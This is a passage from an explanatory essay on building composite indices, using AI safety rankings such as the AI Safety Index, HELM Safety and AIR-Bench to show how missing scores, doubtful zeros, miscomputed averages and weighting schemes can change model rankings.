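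Letter grades can also provide fixed end points. The institute's experts grade companies against written standards for each letter and are not required to compare them with one another. Mistral joined the AI Safety Index in July 2026 and came last. Under min-max scaling with end points taken from the table, adding Mistral could have raised the other companies' scores and changed their order. Under the written standards, it should make no difference unless the contrast with Mistral influenced the experts' grades.

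### What to do about a gap

Tables of real scores have missing entries. When an entity lacks a score, the index's makers can drop that component for everyone, drop the entity, average the scores the entity has, or impute the missing score (fill it in with an estimate).

Dropping a component with missing results keeps the comparison fair, because every entity is scored on the same components. But it discards the other entities' valid results and raises the weight of each remaining component. When Sha and Zhao removed a largely redundant benchmark from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top-ranked model lost first place.

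Dropping the entity works well when a ranking has a few incomplete entries of little interest, but less well when readers want to know about that entity. None of the four collections of safety tests in the July 2026 report includes Meta's newest model, Muse Spark. The institute kept Meta in its company index anyway, so the experts had to grade it on current harms using the five remaining indicators, such as watermarking, privacy and military use. Meta received a D−, the same grade as DeepSeek, but the two grades rest on different evidence because DeepSeek had results on all four collections.

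Averaging the scores that exist is the most common treatment, partly because spreadsheets do it by default. It is a form of imputation. If five scores add up to S, then S/5 equals (S + S/5)/6, so leaving out a sixth score is equivalent to filling it in with the entity's own average on the other five. This assumes the entity would have found the missing test exactly as hard as the rest. The assumption fails whenever the tests differ in difficulty, and the entity then gains from missing a hard test or loses from missing an easy one. Developers who can choose which results to submit also gain by withholding any score below their own average.

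The method does no harm when every entity is missing the same results. For example, some experts on the institute's panel didn't grade every domain, but each expert who graded a domain graded all the companies in it, so a strict grader lowers every company's score.

Explicit imputation at least makes the assumption visible. The simplest estimate is the other entities' average score on the missing component. A better one adjusts that average for how the entity usually compares with the others, or uses the score of the most similar entity. All these estimates look as reliable as measured scores, so the index's makers should mark them as estimates and show how the entity's rank changes under other plausible values.

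### Qwen's missing test

In the July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute lists Risk Index results for eight models, but Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max has no score for Agent Red Teaming, the test of vulnerability to attacks. Its published index of 56.3 is the average of the other five tests, while every other model's index is the average of six. Lower scores are safer, and Qwen ranks fifth.

Leaving Agent Red Teaming out of a model's average makes the model look better than it should. Lower scores are better, and the seven models that took the test average 71.7 on it, against 48.4 on the other five. Qwen is the one model that skipped it. When the averages include only the five tests that all eight models took, Qwen stays at 56.3 but most of the others fall. DeepSeek goes from 60.2 to 54.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 57.7 to 55.6, and Qwen drops to seventh, ahead of only Mistral.

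The possible treatments compare as follows:

| Treatment | Qwen's assumed score on Agent Red Teaming | Qwen's index | Place out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the five other tests (as published) | 56.3 | 56.3 | 5th |
| Use the best score among the other models | 41.5 | 53.9 | 4th |
| Use the other models' average | 71.7 | 58.9 | 6th |
| Use that average plus Qwen's usual gap of 7.9 | 79.6 | 60.2 | 6th, almost level with DeepSeek |
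| Use the score of the most similar model, DeepSeek | 90.9 | 62.1 | 7th |
| Drop the test for every model | – | 56.3 | 7th |

The "usual gap" is the difference between Qwen's average on the five shared tests and the average of the other seven models. DeepSeek is the most similar model because its five scores are closest to Qwen's by Euclidean distance.

Qwen would come fifth only with a score between about 45.5 and 64.5 on the missing test. None of the seven other models scored in that range. The two best, from OpenAI and Anthropic, scored 41.5 and 44.5, and the other five scored 68 or more. Unless Qwen is unlike every other model in the table, its published fifth place is wrong, and sixth or seventh is more likely than fourth. Dropping the test for everyone is a fair way to judge Qwen, but it also moves xAI's Grok past OpenAI's GPT-5.5 into second place.

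### A zero that may not be a result

A missing score can appear in a table as a zero. In the same report's HELM Safety results, where higher is better, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.87 on HarmBench, 0.93 on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, 0.75 on XSTest and 0.00 on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias. The five scores average 0.70, but the published average is 0.87, which is the average of the four without BBQ. The calculation treated the zero as missing, while the table presents it as a score.

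Whether the zero is genuine matters a good deal for Gemini's place:

| Treatment of BBQ | Gemini's average | Place out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out for Gemini only (as published) | 0.87 | Joint 4th |
| Count the zero | 0.70 | 7th |
| Use the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.96 | 0.89 | 4th |
| Leave it out for every model | 0.87 | 6th |

This is doubtful because BBQ offers three answers to each question, so random guessing would get about a third of them right. According to AIMS's *BBQ* page, which hosts answers from one version of HELM Safety, the data cover 999 questions. A score that rounds to 0.00 would mean at most four right answers. To score that low while choosing among the options, a model would more or less have to identify the right answers and avoid them.

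The zero is also out of line with earlier results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists BBQ scores from November 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 and all six models in the table scored between 0.93 and 0.99. Six months later, four out of eight models scored 0.63 or below. Several developers' models are unlikely to have become so much worse at the same test at the same time. A separate evaluation from 2026, *A Safety Report*, gives Gemini 3 Pro an average safety rate of about 88 per cent and singles out a Qwen model's 45 per cent as the poor result on BBQ. This is weaker evidence because Gemini 3 Pro is an earlier model than 3.1, but if it had scored near zero on BBQ, the report would probably have singled out that score instead.

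Blank or wrongly formatted answers may be the cause, though HELM's documents don't settle the matter. Kaiyom and colleagues score BBQ by exact match, so such answers count as wrong even if the model chose the right option. HELM's software has had trouble with them before. The release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* include a correction to the handling of empty responses in another safety test and a change to how the software handles content that Gemini blocks. They also include an option to process output before scoring for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. HELM's Arabic ranking excluded models whose reasoning could not be switched off (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

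A model's reasoning can also use up its output limit before it answers. In *Regression bug in 2.5 family*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a contributor suggests that a Gemini model used all 100 of its allowed tokens (word fragments) on reasoning and had none left for a reply. A multiple-choice test with a tight output limit could then record only blank answers. This is a guess about HELM, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.96 is evidence against it, because that model also reasons before answering.

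HELM publishes the models' answers for all its rankings, so a reader can check whether Gemini's zero is a real score. If the answers are blank or malformed, the result is missing and should be treated the same way as Qwen's. If they are properly formatted but wrong, the zero is valid and Gemini's average is 0.70. Until someone has checked, a report should treat the score as unknown and give Gemini's place as between fourth and seventh.

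A corrected figure may not appear in HELM's own table. The institute retrieved its scores on 31 May 2026, and HELM stopped active development the next day. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers may still fix significant bugs, but they will not add new evaluations to the rankings. The code remains public, so others can rerun the test.

Mistral Large 3's BBQ score of 0.14 is also doubtful. It is far below the one third expected from guessing, yet it counts in full towards Mistral's average of 0.67. Strong bias can push a model's score below a third, so 0.14 is more plausible than zero, but it deserves the same check as Gemini's score. Without BBQ, Mistral would average about 0.8 and overtake Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which has a perfect 1.00 on BBQ but does much worse on XSTest.

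### Recomputing the published averages

Recalculating the averages reveals both problems and takes a few minutes with a spreadsheet. Anyone who relies on a composite index should do this for every entity before looking at the ranking. Rounding explains small differences. If the index gives scores and averages to two decimal places, each can be off by up to 0.005, so the recalculated average should be within 0.01 of the printed one.

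If the difference is larger, the published figure offers a clue to the cause. If it equals the average of only some of the scores, the makers probably left the others out. If it lies elsewhere between the lowest and highest scores, they may have used unequal weights. If it lies outside that range, unequal weights can't explain it, because a weighted mean with positive weights always lies between its lowest and highest components.

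The July 2026 report contains an example of the last kind. AIR-Bench, another test from HELM, measures how often a model properly refuses 5,694 requests that break regulations or company policies. The Future of Life Institute gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.81 for system and operational risks, 0.83 for content safety, 0.82 for societal risks and 0.85 for legal and rights-related risks. It lists the average as 0.77, which is below all four scores, while their plain mean is 0.83. Using the plain mean would put Gemini fifth of the eight models instead of tied for sixth with Grok.

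Two other averages in the table are off by more than rounding allows. Grok's is listed as 0.77, but its four scores average 0.79. Mistral's is listed as 0.40, but its scores average about 0.33. The institute describes the average as a mean over all the tests, so categories with more requests may count for more. That could explain a difference like Grok's, but not Gemini's. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), all eight published averages match the plain mean of the categories. Either the calculation changed between the two editions, or the averages and category scores come from different sets of results, or somebody copied a number wrongly. The table alone isn't enough to tell which figures are right, so a careful reader would check HELM's results before using either.

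These averages were part of the evidence the experts had when they graded Google DeepMind on current harms. The doubtful HELM Safety figure may overstate Gemini's safety, and the AIR-Bench figure may understate it. Because the experts set their own weights, nobody outside the panel can work out how either figure affected the grade.

Readers can check the overall scores in the AI Safety Index only roughly, because the institute publishes the domain results as letters. Converting the letters back to numbers and averaging them gives all nine companies a score 0.06 to 0.31 points lower than the published one. The institute appears to round down when it assigns letters. For example, Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 gets a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B− (2.7). The lost decimals can affect the order. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87 in the published scores, but averaging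 the letters puts Alibaba Cloud ahead by 0.68 to 0.57.

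## Choosing the weights, and the case for and against equal ones

Once every component is on a common scale, the index's makers decide how much each one counts. The OECD says that most choose equal weights, and that this is also a judgement because it implies that all the components are worth the same. The best evidence for equal weights comes from forecasting, where researchers can check forecasts against what happened, but a safety index has no such outcome to check against.

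### The case for equal weights

Equal weights are easy to understand and to check. A reader can recompute the index from the component scores alone, which is how the errors over Qwen and Gemini were found. Equal weights also make it harder for an index's makers to favour an entity. In the earlier example, a small change to the weights could have made B win. Makers who commit to equal weights can't make that change, although they can still choose the components.

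Another common reason for equal weights is a lack of data for setting them any other way. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark that tests whether AI-controlled robots stay within their permissions, recover safely from failures and keep proper records. They call equal weighting a neutral default that favours no dimension in advance.

Suppose a correct set of weights exists, but the makers of the index have no reason to expect a higher weight on one component than on another. The weights add up to one, so the expected weight on each of k components is 1/k. Since the index is a weighted sum, an entity's expected score under the unknown weights is the plain average of its component scores. Equal weights are then the best estimate, even if the makers are sure the correct weights are unequal.

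### Evidence from forecasting

Psychologists have compared equal weights with weights fitted to data. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, calls a weighted sum "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict some outcome, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, such as intuition, chance or a decision to make them equal. In the studies he summarises, researchers used several scores per case to predict an outcome, and then measured how well each method's predictions correlated with it:

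| Outcome | Average human judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The random weights all had the right sign, so a better score always raised the prediction. Even these weights did better than the average judge. Equal weights did better still, and in two of the three cases they beat weights fitted to earlier data.

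Fitted weights can predict worse than equal weights because they partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes reports that they need about 15 or 20 cases per component before they outperform equal weights on new data. The study of diagnoses had 861 patients and 11 scores, or 78 patients per score, and fitted weights did clearly better. Equal weights did slightly better in the study of grades, which had 90 students and ten scores. An index that ranks eight AI models on six tests has just over one case per component, so its makers couldn't fit reliable weights even if they had an outcome to fit them to.

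Equal weights also do well because averaging cancels some of the error in the separate scores. Suppose that k standardised components each correlate at r with the outcome and at ρ with one another. Their average then correlates with the outcome at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With six components and both correlations at 0.3, the average correlates with the outcome at 0.46, well above any single component.

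Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much accuracy we lose by using equal weights when the correct weights are known. He assumed k uncorrelated, standardised components whose correct weights are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and replaced each weight with 0.5. This reduces the share of the outcome's variance that the sum explains by k/48 on average. (The paper gives k/96, but the average squared distance of such a weight from 0.5 is 1/48, so the loss is twice as large.) With three components the loss is still modest, since the correct weights would explain about 81 per cent of the variance on average and equal weights 75 per cent.

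Wainer also draws on work by Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), who found that equal weights are insensitive to outliers and often predict new cases better than fitted weights. But they would use fitted weights if a large sample showed that the correct weights differ. Wainer goes further and holds that unequal weights are rarely worth the trouble when prediction is the only aim.

### Where a safety index differs

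These results depend on three conditions. Each component must have a known direction, so that a higher score always predicts more of the outcome. The components should correlate positively with one another, or at least not negatively. There must also be an outcome to predict, because "nearly as accurate" has no meaning without one.

It is usually clear whether a higher or lower score on a safety test is better. Refusal rate is an exception, because refusing more requests makes a model safer only up to a point, after which it just makes the model less useful. HELM Safety includes XSTest for this reason.

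Positive correlation is a more serious difficulty. Take two standardised components, X and Y, with a correlation of ρ. One maker gives Y twice the weight of X, and another does the opposite. Their two indices correlate at

corr(X + 2Y, 2X + Y) = (4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the two indices correlate at 0.93, so the makers' disagreement hardly matters. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the figure is 0.80, which Dawes also gives. It drops quickly as ρ becomes negative. At the −0.64 that Sha and Zhao found between MATH and MuSR in one set of models, the two indices would correlate at only about 0.33, and at −0.8 they would be uncorrelated.

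Some safety tests conflict in this way. In Ren and colleagues' results, ETHICS correlates with general capability at 0.82 and the biosecurity part of WMDP at −0.88. If both figures come from the same models, it follows mathematically that the two tests correlate with each other at −0.45 or below. If two index makers disagreed about how to weight just these two tests, their indices would correlate at about 0.55 at most. The forecasting research therefore gives no reason to think that the weights in such an index are unimportant.

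Two indices can be highly correlated and still put different entries first. When Sha and Zhao varied the weights of the Open LLM Leaderboard but kept them close to equal, the leader sometimes changed. Forecasters who admit the best 20 of 200 applicants can tolerate a few swaps, but in a published ranking a swap at the top changes the winner.

The last condition, an outcome to predict, is missing. Nobody has a count of the harm each AI model has done or will do, so an index's weights can't be tested against it. Dawes thinks equal weights can still be useful in such cases, provided people know which components matter and in which direction. His main example is the Denver police department's choice of a new bullet in the 1970s. The police wanted one that would stop an attacker more reliably, while civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it might cause. The researchers Hammond and Adelman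 asked the policymakers what the bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the candidates on three components: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. The winning bullet had more stopping power than the old one and was less likely to injure, and all parties accepted it.

Equal weights were only partly responsible for this. By Dawes's own account, all but eight bullets were worse than some rival on one criterion and no better on the other, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of the eight. Most of the progress came from deciding what the bullet should do separately from judging which bullet did it. The weights were also less even than they looked. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so avoiding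 injury had about two thirds of the weight and stopping power one third. Nobody seems to have chosen that balance, though the city may well have wanted it.

### The judgement inside equal weights

Equal weights set a trade-off between the components, whether or not the makers have thought about it. On the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, a one-point improvement in refusing hazardous virology questions counts as much as a one-point improvement in calibration on academic questions. Someone might defend that trade-off, for example by arguing that overconfidence affects far more users. But readers can't tell from a stated weight of one sixth whether the makers considered the matter or simply divided by six. The OECD warns that equal weights may disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis, for instance where the makers know too little about causes or can't agree.

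The argument from ignorance has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how the makers divide up the subject. Qin and colleagues sort 18 measures into four families and give each family a quarter of the weight, split equally among its measures. The families differ in size:

| Family | Measures | Weight per measure | Family's weight if all 18 measures counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying within permissions | 3 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
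| Recovering from failure | 4 | 6.3% | 22.2% |
| Remaining safe through upgrades | 5 | 5.0% | 27.8% |
| Accountability | 6 | 4.2% | 33.3% |

Under the published scheme, the rate of unauthorised actions counts twice as much as the completeness of the audit record. If the makers had weighted each measure equally, accountability would have counted twice as much as staying within permissions. Both schemes are equal weighting, one of groups of measures and the other of individual measures, and a person with no view on the weights has no reason to prefer either. The AI Safety Index involves the same choice. Its current harms domain has nine of the 37 indicators and a sixth of the weight, but would have nearly a quarter of the weight if all the indicators counted equally.

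Equal weights are easiest to defend at a level of the index where the makers can justify how they divided it, such as into four aims that a regulator has set out and refuses to rank. They are hardest to defend when the makers believe that one component matters far more than another. Simplicity is a poor excuse in that case, because a table of unequal weights is only a few lines long.

### Asking experts

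The simplest way to get unequal weights is to ask experts on the subject. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the components, and each component's average becomes its weight. If three experts give component 1 a total of 150 points out of 300, its weight is 50 per cent. The index's makers can then show the experts the averages and repeat the exercise until the answers stop changing much.

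The OECD considers this method workable for up to ten or twelve components, beyond which the experts find it hard to keep the whole list in mind. It also advises index makers to choose people who know the whole subject, since ornithologists weighting a biodiversity index, for example, would probably give too much weight to birds. For the top level of a broad index, where theweights compare things like the economy and the environment, the handbook suggests treating ordinary voters as the experts. The same could be said of a safety index that weighs biased answers against help with weapons, because specialists can estimate how likely each harm is but have no special authority over how much people should mind it.

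The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed, replaces the single large question with many small ones. For every pair of components, the expert says which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Suppose that an expert considers patents twice as important as royalties, royalties twice as important as Internet use, and patents three times as important as Internet use:

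| | Patents | Royalties | Internet | Geometric mean of row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.82 | 54% |
| Royalties | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 30% |
| Internet | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.55 | 16% |

The weights are the entries of the table's principal eigenvector, scaled to add up to one. With three components, they are exactly proportional to the geometric means of the rows. The expert's answers are slightly inconsistent, because the two ratios of two imply a third ratio of four, and the expert said three. The inconsistency ratio, which measures this, is about 0.01 here, and anything below 0.1 is acceptable by the usual rule of thumb.

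The repeated questions make the weights less sensitive to any one slip, but their number grows quickly, from 28 comparisons for eight components to 190 for twenty. Averaging respondents' weights can also conceal a lot of disagreement. The OECD handbook prints a full comparison table for the eight components of the Technology Achievement Index, presumably from one respondent. The weights work out at about 23 per cent for patents and 7 per cent for university enrolment in that table, but the average weights the handbook then uses are 9 and 25 per cent.

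In both methods, experts say how important each component is, but the index uses their answers as exchange rates between components, a flaw Paruolo and colleagues warned about. A respondent may think that safeguards against biological misuse are the most important component and still see little value in raising their score from 98 to 99. It would be better to ask how many points on one component would make up for losing ten on another, over the range in which the entities differ. In conjoint analysis, a similar technique from market research, respondents choose between complete profiles, such as two imaginary countries, and the analyst infers from their choices what they were willing to trade.

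### Letting the data set the weights

Makers who distrust opinions sometimes derive the weights from the scores. Principal components analysis, which can reveal overlap, can also produce weights. The OECD demonstrates one version on the Technology Achievement Index:

1. Keep the few principal components, or factors, that account for most of the variation. The usual rules are that each has an eigenvalue above one (more variance than a single original component) and explains over 10 per cent of the variance, and that together they explain over 60 per cent. The handbook keeps four, which explain 87 per cent, although the fourth has an eigenvalue of only 0.9.
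2. Rotate the factors, so that each original component correlates strongly with as few of them as possible. These correlations are the loadings.
3. Square the loadings and scale them to add up to one within each factor. Assign each component to the factor on which its scaled value is highest. Patents get 0.67 on the second factor.
4. Multiply by that factor's share of the explained variance. The second factor's share is 0.20, so patents get about 0.13.
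5. Divide by the total of these products, about 0.79, so that the weights add up to one. Patents end up with 17 per cent.

The procedure looks objective, but it includes several choices. If the analyst extracts the factors by maximum likelihood, another standard method, the weight on university enrolment falls from 16 per cent to 2. The weights from the two expert methods are different again:

| Component | Points from experts | Pairwise comparison | Principal components | Maximum likelihood |
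|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 11% | 9% | 17% | 19% |
| Royalties | 11% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Internet | 11% | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Technology exports | 18% | 21% | 7% | 7% |
| Telephones | 10% | 5% | 8% | 15% |
| Electricity | 6% | 6% | 12% | 11% |
| Schooling | 15% | 18% | 14% | 19% |
| University enrolment | 18% | 25% | 16% | 2% |

Finland comes first in the handbook's rankings with equal weights, with principal-component weights and with both sets of expert weights. South Korea is fifth with equal weights but second with pairwise comparison, which puts nearly half the weight on technology exports and university enrolment. Norway is ninth with principal-component weights and sixteenth with pairwise comparison.

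A deeper objection is that correlations contain no information about importance. The handbook says this too, and describes the weights as a correction for overlap between components. They may not correct for overlap well either. In the earlier example, the first two of three components correlate at 0.9 and the third is unrelated to either. With two factors, the five steps give weights of about 33, 33 and 34 per cent. The near-duplicates keep about two thirds of the weight, almost exactly as under equal weighting, whereas a scheme designed to correct for duplicates would give them not much more than half.

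Some makers use only the first principal component, which gives a worse result in this example. The two near-duplicates get half the weight each and the third component gets none, because the first principal component captures what the components have in common. In a safety index, that common factor may well be general capability. Tests on which more capable models score lower could even get negative weights, so a model would lose points for lacking knowledge useful for weapons. Weights taken from principal components depend on how scores correlate among this year's entities rather than on the maker's judgment of what matters.

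### Weighting by severity of harm

Safety tests offer a more natural basis for unequal weights, since some failures do more damage than others. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses weights based on severity to score how securely AI models write code. The benchmark has 98 tasks based on real security flaws at the Chinese technology company Alibaba. For most tasks, the software checks that the model's code works and then attacks it. Security engineers sorted the flaws into three levels, which determine the weight of each task. Critical flaws, which can let an attacker take over the system, have a weight of 4. High flaws, which can expose sensitive data, have a weight of 2, and medium flaws, which have limited effects or are hard to exploit, have a weight of 1.

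| Severity | Tasks | Share with equal weights | Share with severity weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 34 | 35% | 55% |
| High | 49 | 50% | 39% |
| Medium | 15 | 15% | 6% |

The choice of weights can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model passes 60 per cent of critical tasks, 90 per cent of high ones and all the medium ones, while another passes 80, 78 and 70 per cent. The first model leads by 81 to 77 with equal weights, but the second leads by 79 to 74 with severity weights. The severity-weighted ranking is surely more useful to a company worried about intruders.

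Severity weights rest on assumptions too. Chen and colleagues explain how they assign a flaw to a level but give no reason for the weights of 4, 2 and 1, which imply that one takeover is as bad as two data leaks. Real losses may differ by much more. Each level's share of the score also depends on how many tasks it contains. The weights change the share of each programming language as well. Most of the C and C++ tasks are critical, so those languages' share of the score rises from 15 to 21 per cent, while Java's falls from 54 to 44. The benchmark separately gives tasks without a security hint four times the weight of tasks with one. Its makers also publish an unweighted score and scores for each language, which readers who disagree with the weights can use instead.

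Ideally, a test's weight would be the amount of harm that one more point prevents, which depends on how often the failure occurs in use and how bad it is. The weights would then be estimates of fact, like the shares of the three virus strains in the vaccine example. This harm is easier to estimate for flaws in code, where companies keep records of attacks, than for lying under pressure or help with virology. But a rough estimate that others can dispute is better than a weight with no reason behind it, provided the makers of the index show how changing the estimate changes the ranking.

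### Benefit of the doubt

Unlike these methods, which give every entity the same weights, benefit-of-the-doubt weighting gives each entity the weights most favorable to it. Economists first proposed it for comparing countries' economic performance, and Cherchye and colleagues later developed it for composite indices. The idea is that governments have different priorities. A country that spends heavily on schools and little on roads may have good reasons, so it seems fair to judge it mainly on schools.

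The method solves a small optimisation problem for each entity. Let xᵢ(c) be the score of entity c on component i. In the form that the OECD gives, the index for entity c is

the maximum of Σ wᵢxᵢ(c) over all weights wᵢ,

subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ(j) ≤ 1 for every entity j in the ranking,

and wᵢ ≥ 0 for every component i.

This is a linear programme, meaning that the quantity to maximise and the quantities constrained are all weighted sums, and standard software solves it immediately. The weights need not add up to one, because the first constraint sets the scale by preventing any entity, including c, from scoring above 1 under c's weights. A result of 1 means that no rival beats c under some set of weights. A result of 0.8 means that c scores only 80 per cent as much as the best entity, even with the weights most favourable to c.

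To see what goes wrong, take A and B from the earlier example and add a third entity, D, which is poor at everything except component 3:

| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 45 | 60.0 |
| B | 60 | 58 | 59 | 59.0 |
| D | 20 | 20 | 70 | 36.7 |

Each entity can put all its weight on the component where it leads. D chooses a weight of 1/70 on component 3 and zero on the others. Its own score is then 70/70 = 1, and its rivals score less:

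| Weights chosen to suit | A's score | B's score | D's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1/95 on component 1 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| B: 1/58 on component 2 | 0.69 | **1.00** | 0.34 |
| D: 1/70 on component 3 | 0.64 | 0.84 | **1.00** |

The index scores each entity under its own weights, so all three tie for first place with 1.00, although D's mean is more than 20 points below the others'. Any entity that leads on one component can get 1.00 in the same way, whatever its other scores. In a ranking of eight models on six tests, six models could tie for first if each led on a different test. Without limits on the weights, one strong score can therefore affect the ranking more than it would in an ordinary average.

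The usual remedy is to limit the weights. Suppose that every component must have at least 20 per cent of the total weight, which also means that none can have more than 60. In the programme this adds one constraint per component, wᵢ ≥ 0.2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃). D's best choice is now 20, 20 and 60 per cent. On a scale from 0 to 100, this gives D 50 points, A 54 and B 59, so D's index is 50/59, or 0.85. A and B can still each find weights that put them first. The results for stricter limits are these:

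| Minimum share for each component | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 32% | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.64 |
| 33.3% (equal weights) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

D drops out of contention as soon as the limits on the weights are at all strict, but A and B stay tied until the minimum share exceeds about 31.6 per cent, which leaves almost no room to vary the weights. This is a fair summary of the evidence, because D isn't the best of the three under any balanced weighting and the order of A and B depends on very small differences in the weights.

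The type of limit also matters. The OECD describes a later version by Cherchye and colleagues that restricts each component's share of the entity's final score, rather than its share of the weight. If each component must supply at least 20 per cent of the final score, A and B still get 1.00 but D falls to 0.58. D's scores of 20 on the first two components are so low that those components need a lot of weight to supply their share, and D's rivals do much better on them.

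In the handbook's results for the Technology Achievement Index, Finland, the United States and Sweden tie at 1.00. Japan scores 0.87. Its perfect 100 for patents would have tied it for first if the weights had been unrestricted, but the printed weights all lie between 0.13 and 0.22. Norway rises to fifth, from twelfth with equal weights.

The method makes it hard for governments to complain about their weights, since any others within the limits would have given them the same score or a lower one. But the scores become hard to compare, because each country is scored with its own weights. Several sets of weights may suit a leading country equally well, so its weights may be a poor guide to its priorities. And a country already at 1.00 can improve without its index rising.

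For AI safety, the main problem with benefit-of-the-doubt weighting is that it respects each developer's priorities. A government answers to the people who benefit or suffer from its choice between schools and roads. A developer that neglects safeguards against biological misuse puts at risk people who never agreed to that choice, so it should not be able to reduce the weight on those safeguards because it does well on something else. The method is more useful here as a check on claims. If a company says its model is the safest, but the model scores below 1 even with generous limits on the weights, no weighting within those limits supports the claim.

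## Measuring how much each component really moves the ranking

Components with equal stated weights seldom have equal influence, as the example of the university dean showed. For example, a component on which every entity scores the same cannot affect the order, whatever its weight. Influence depends on how the scores vary and correlate, so the index's makers can calculate it only once they have the scores.

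### The covariance share

The simplest measure of influence is the covariance share. For component i it is

Cov(wᵢxᵢ, Y) / Var(Y)

Here wᵢxᵢ is the amount that component i adds to an entity's index score, Y. The covariance is large if entities that get a lot from the component also tend to have high index scores. The components' amounts add up to Y, so their covariances with Y add up to Cov(Y, Y), which is Var(Y), and the shares add up to one.

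The covariance share can also be understood through pairs of entities. For any pair, some fraction of the gap between their index scores comes from component i. The covariance share is the average of that fraction over all pairs, weighted by the square of each pair's gap. Pairs with widely separated scores therefore affect the shares much more than close rivals do.

The idea comes from testing in education and psychology. Paruolo and colleagues trace it to Stanley and Wang, who called it the effective weight in 1968. *The achieved weights of examination components*, from the English exam board AQA, calls a component's actual contribution to exam results its "achieved weight" and notes that components rarely contribute equally.

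A component's share can be negative if entities that score high on it tend to have low index scores. Paruolo and colleagues therefore object to treating the shares as portions of the variance.

### HELM Safety in November 2025

HELM Safety shows how far influence can be from the stated weight. The Future of Life Institute retrieved these scores for six models on 3 November 2025:

| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Average |
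|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

HarmBench runs from 0.40 to 0.98, while every score on the other four tests lies between 0.92 and 1.00. Each test has a stated weight of a fifth. Equal weights cancel out of the formula, so we can use each model's total over the five tests instead of its average. The mean HarmBench score is 0.68 and the mean total is 4.563. For each model, we multiply its distance from the first mean by its distance from the second:

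| Model | HarmBench minus mean | Total minus mean | Product | Total minus mean, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.347 | 0.1040 | 0.1202 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.287 | 0.0688 | 0.0822 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.03 | 0.007 | −0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.02 | −0.033 | 0.0007 | 0.0011 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.21 | −0.233 | 0.0490 | 0.0544 |
| Grok 4 | −0.28 | −0.373 | 0.1045 | 0.1394 |
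| Sum | | | 0.3268 | 0.3973 |

HarmBench has a stated weight of 20 per cent, but its covariance share is 0.3268/0.3973, or about 82 per cent. The same calculation gives 8.7 per cent for SimpleSafetyTests, 4.6 for BBQ, 4.0 for AnthropicRedTeam and 0.5 for XSTest. XSTest is in the index to catch models that refuse too much or too little, but it has almost no effect on these results.

Ranking the six models on HarmBench alone would give the same order as the index, except that Llama 4 Maverick (0.66) would pass Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.65). Gemini's narrow lead over Llama in the index comes from the other tests, so a component with a share of 82 per cent does not necessarily decide the order of every pair.

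### The correlation ratio

Paruolo and colleagues prefer another measure, the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | xᵢ] is the average index score of entities with a given score on component i. The ratio is the fraction by which the variance of the index would fall, on average, if component i were fixed at a single value. To estimate it, an analyst fits a smooth curve to the index as a function of the component, then divides the variance of the fitted values by the variance of the index.

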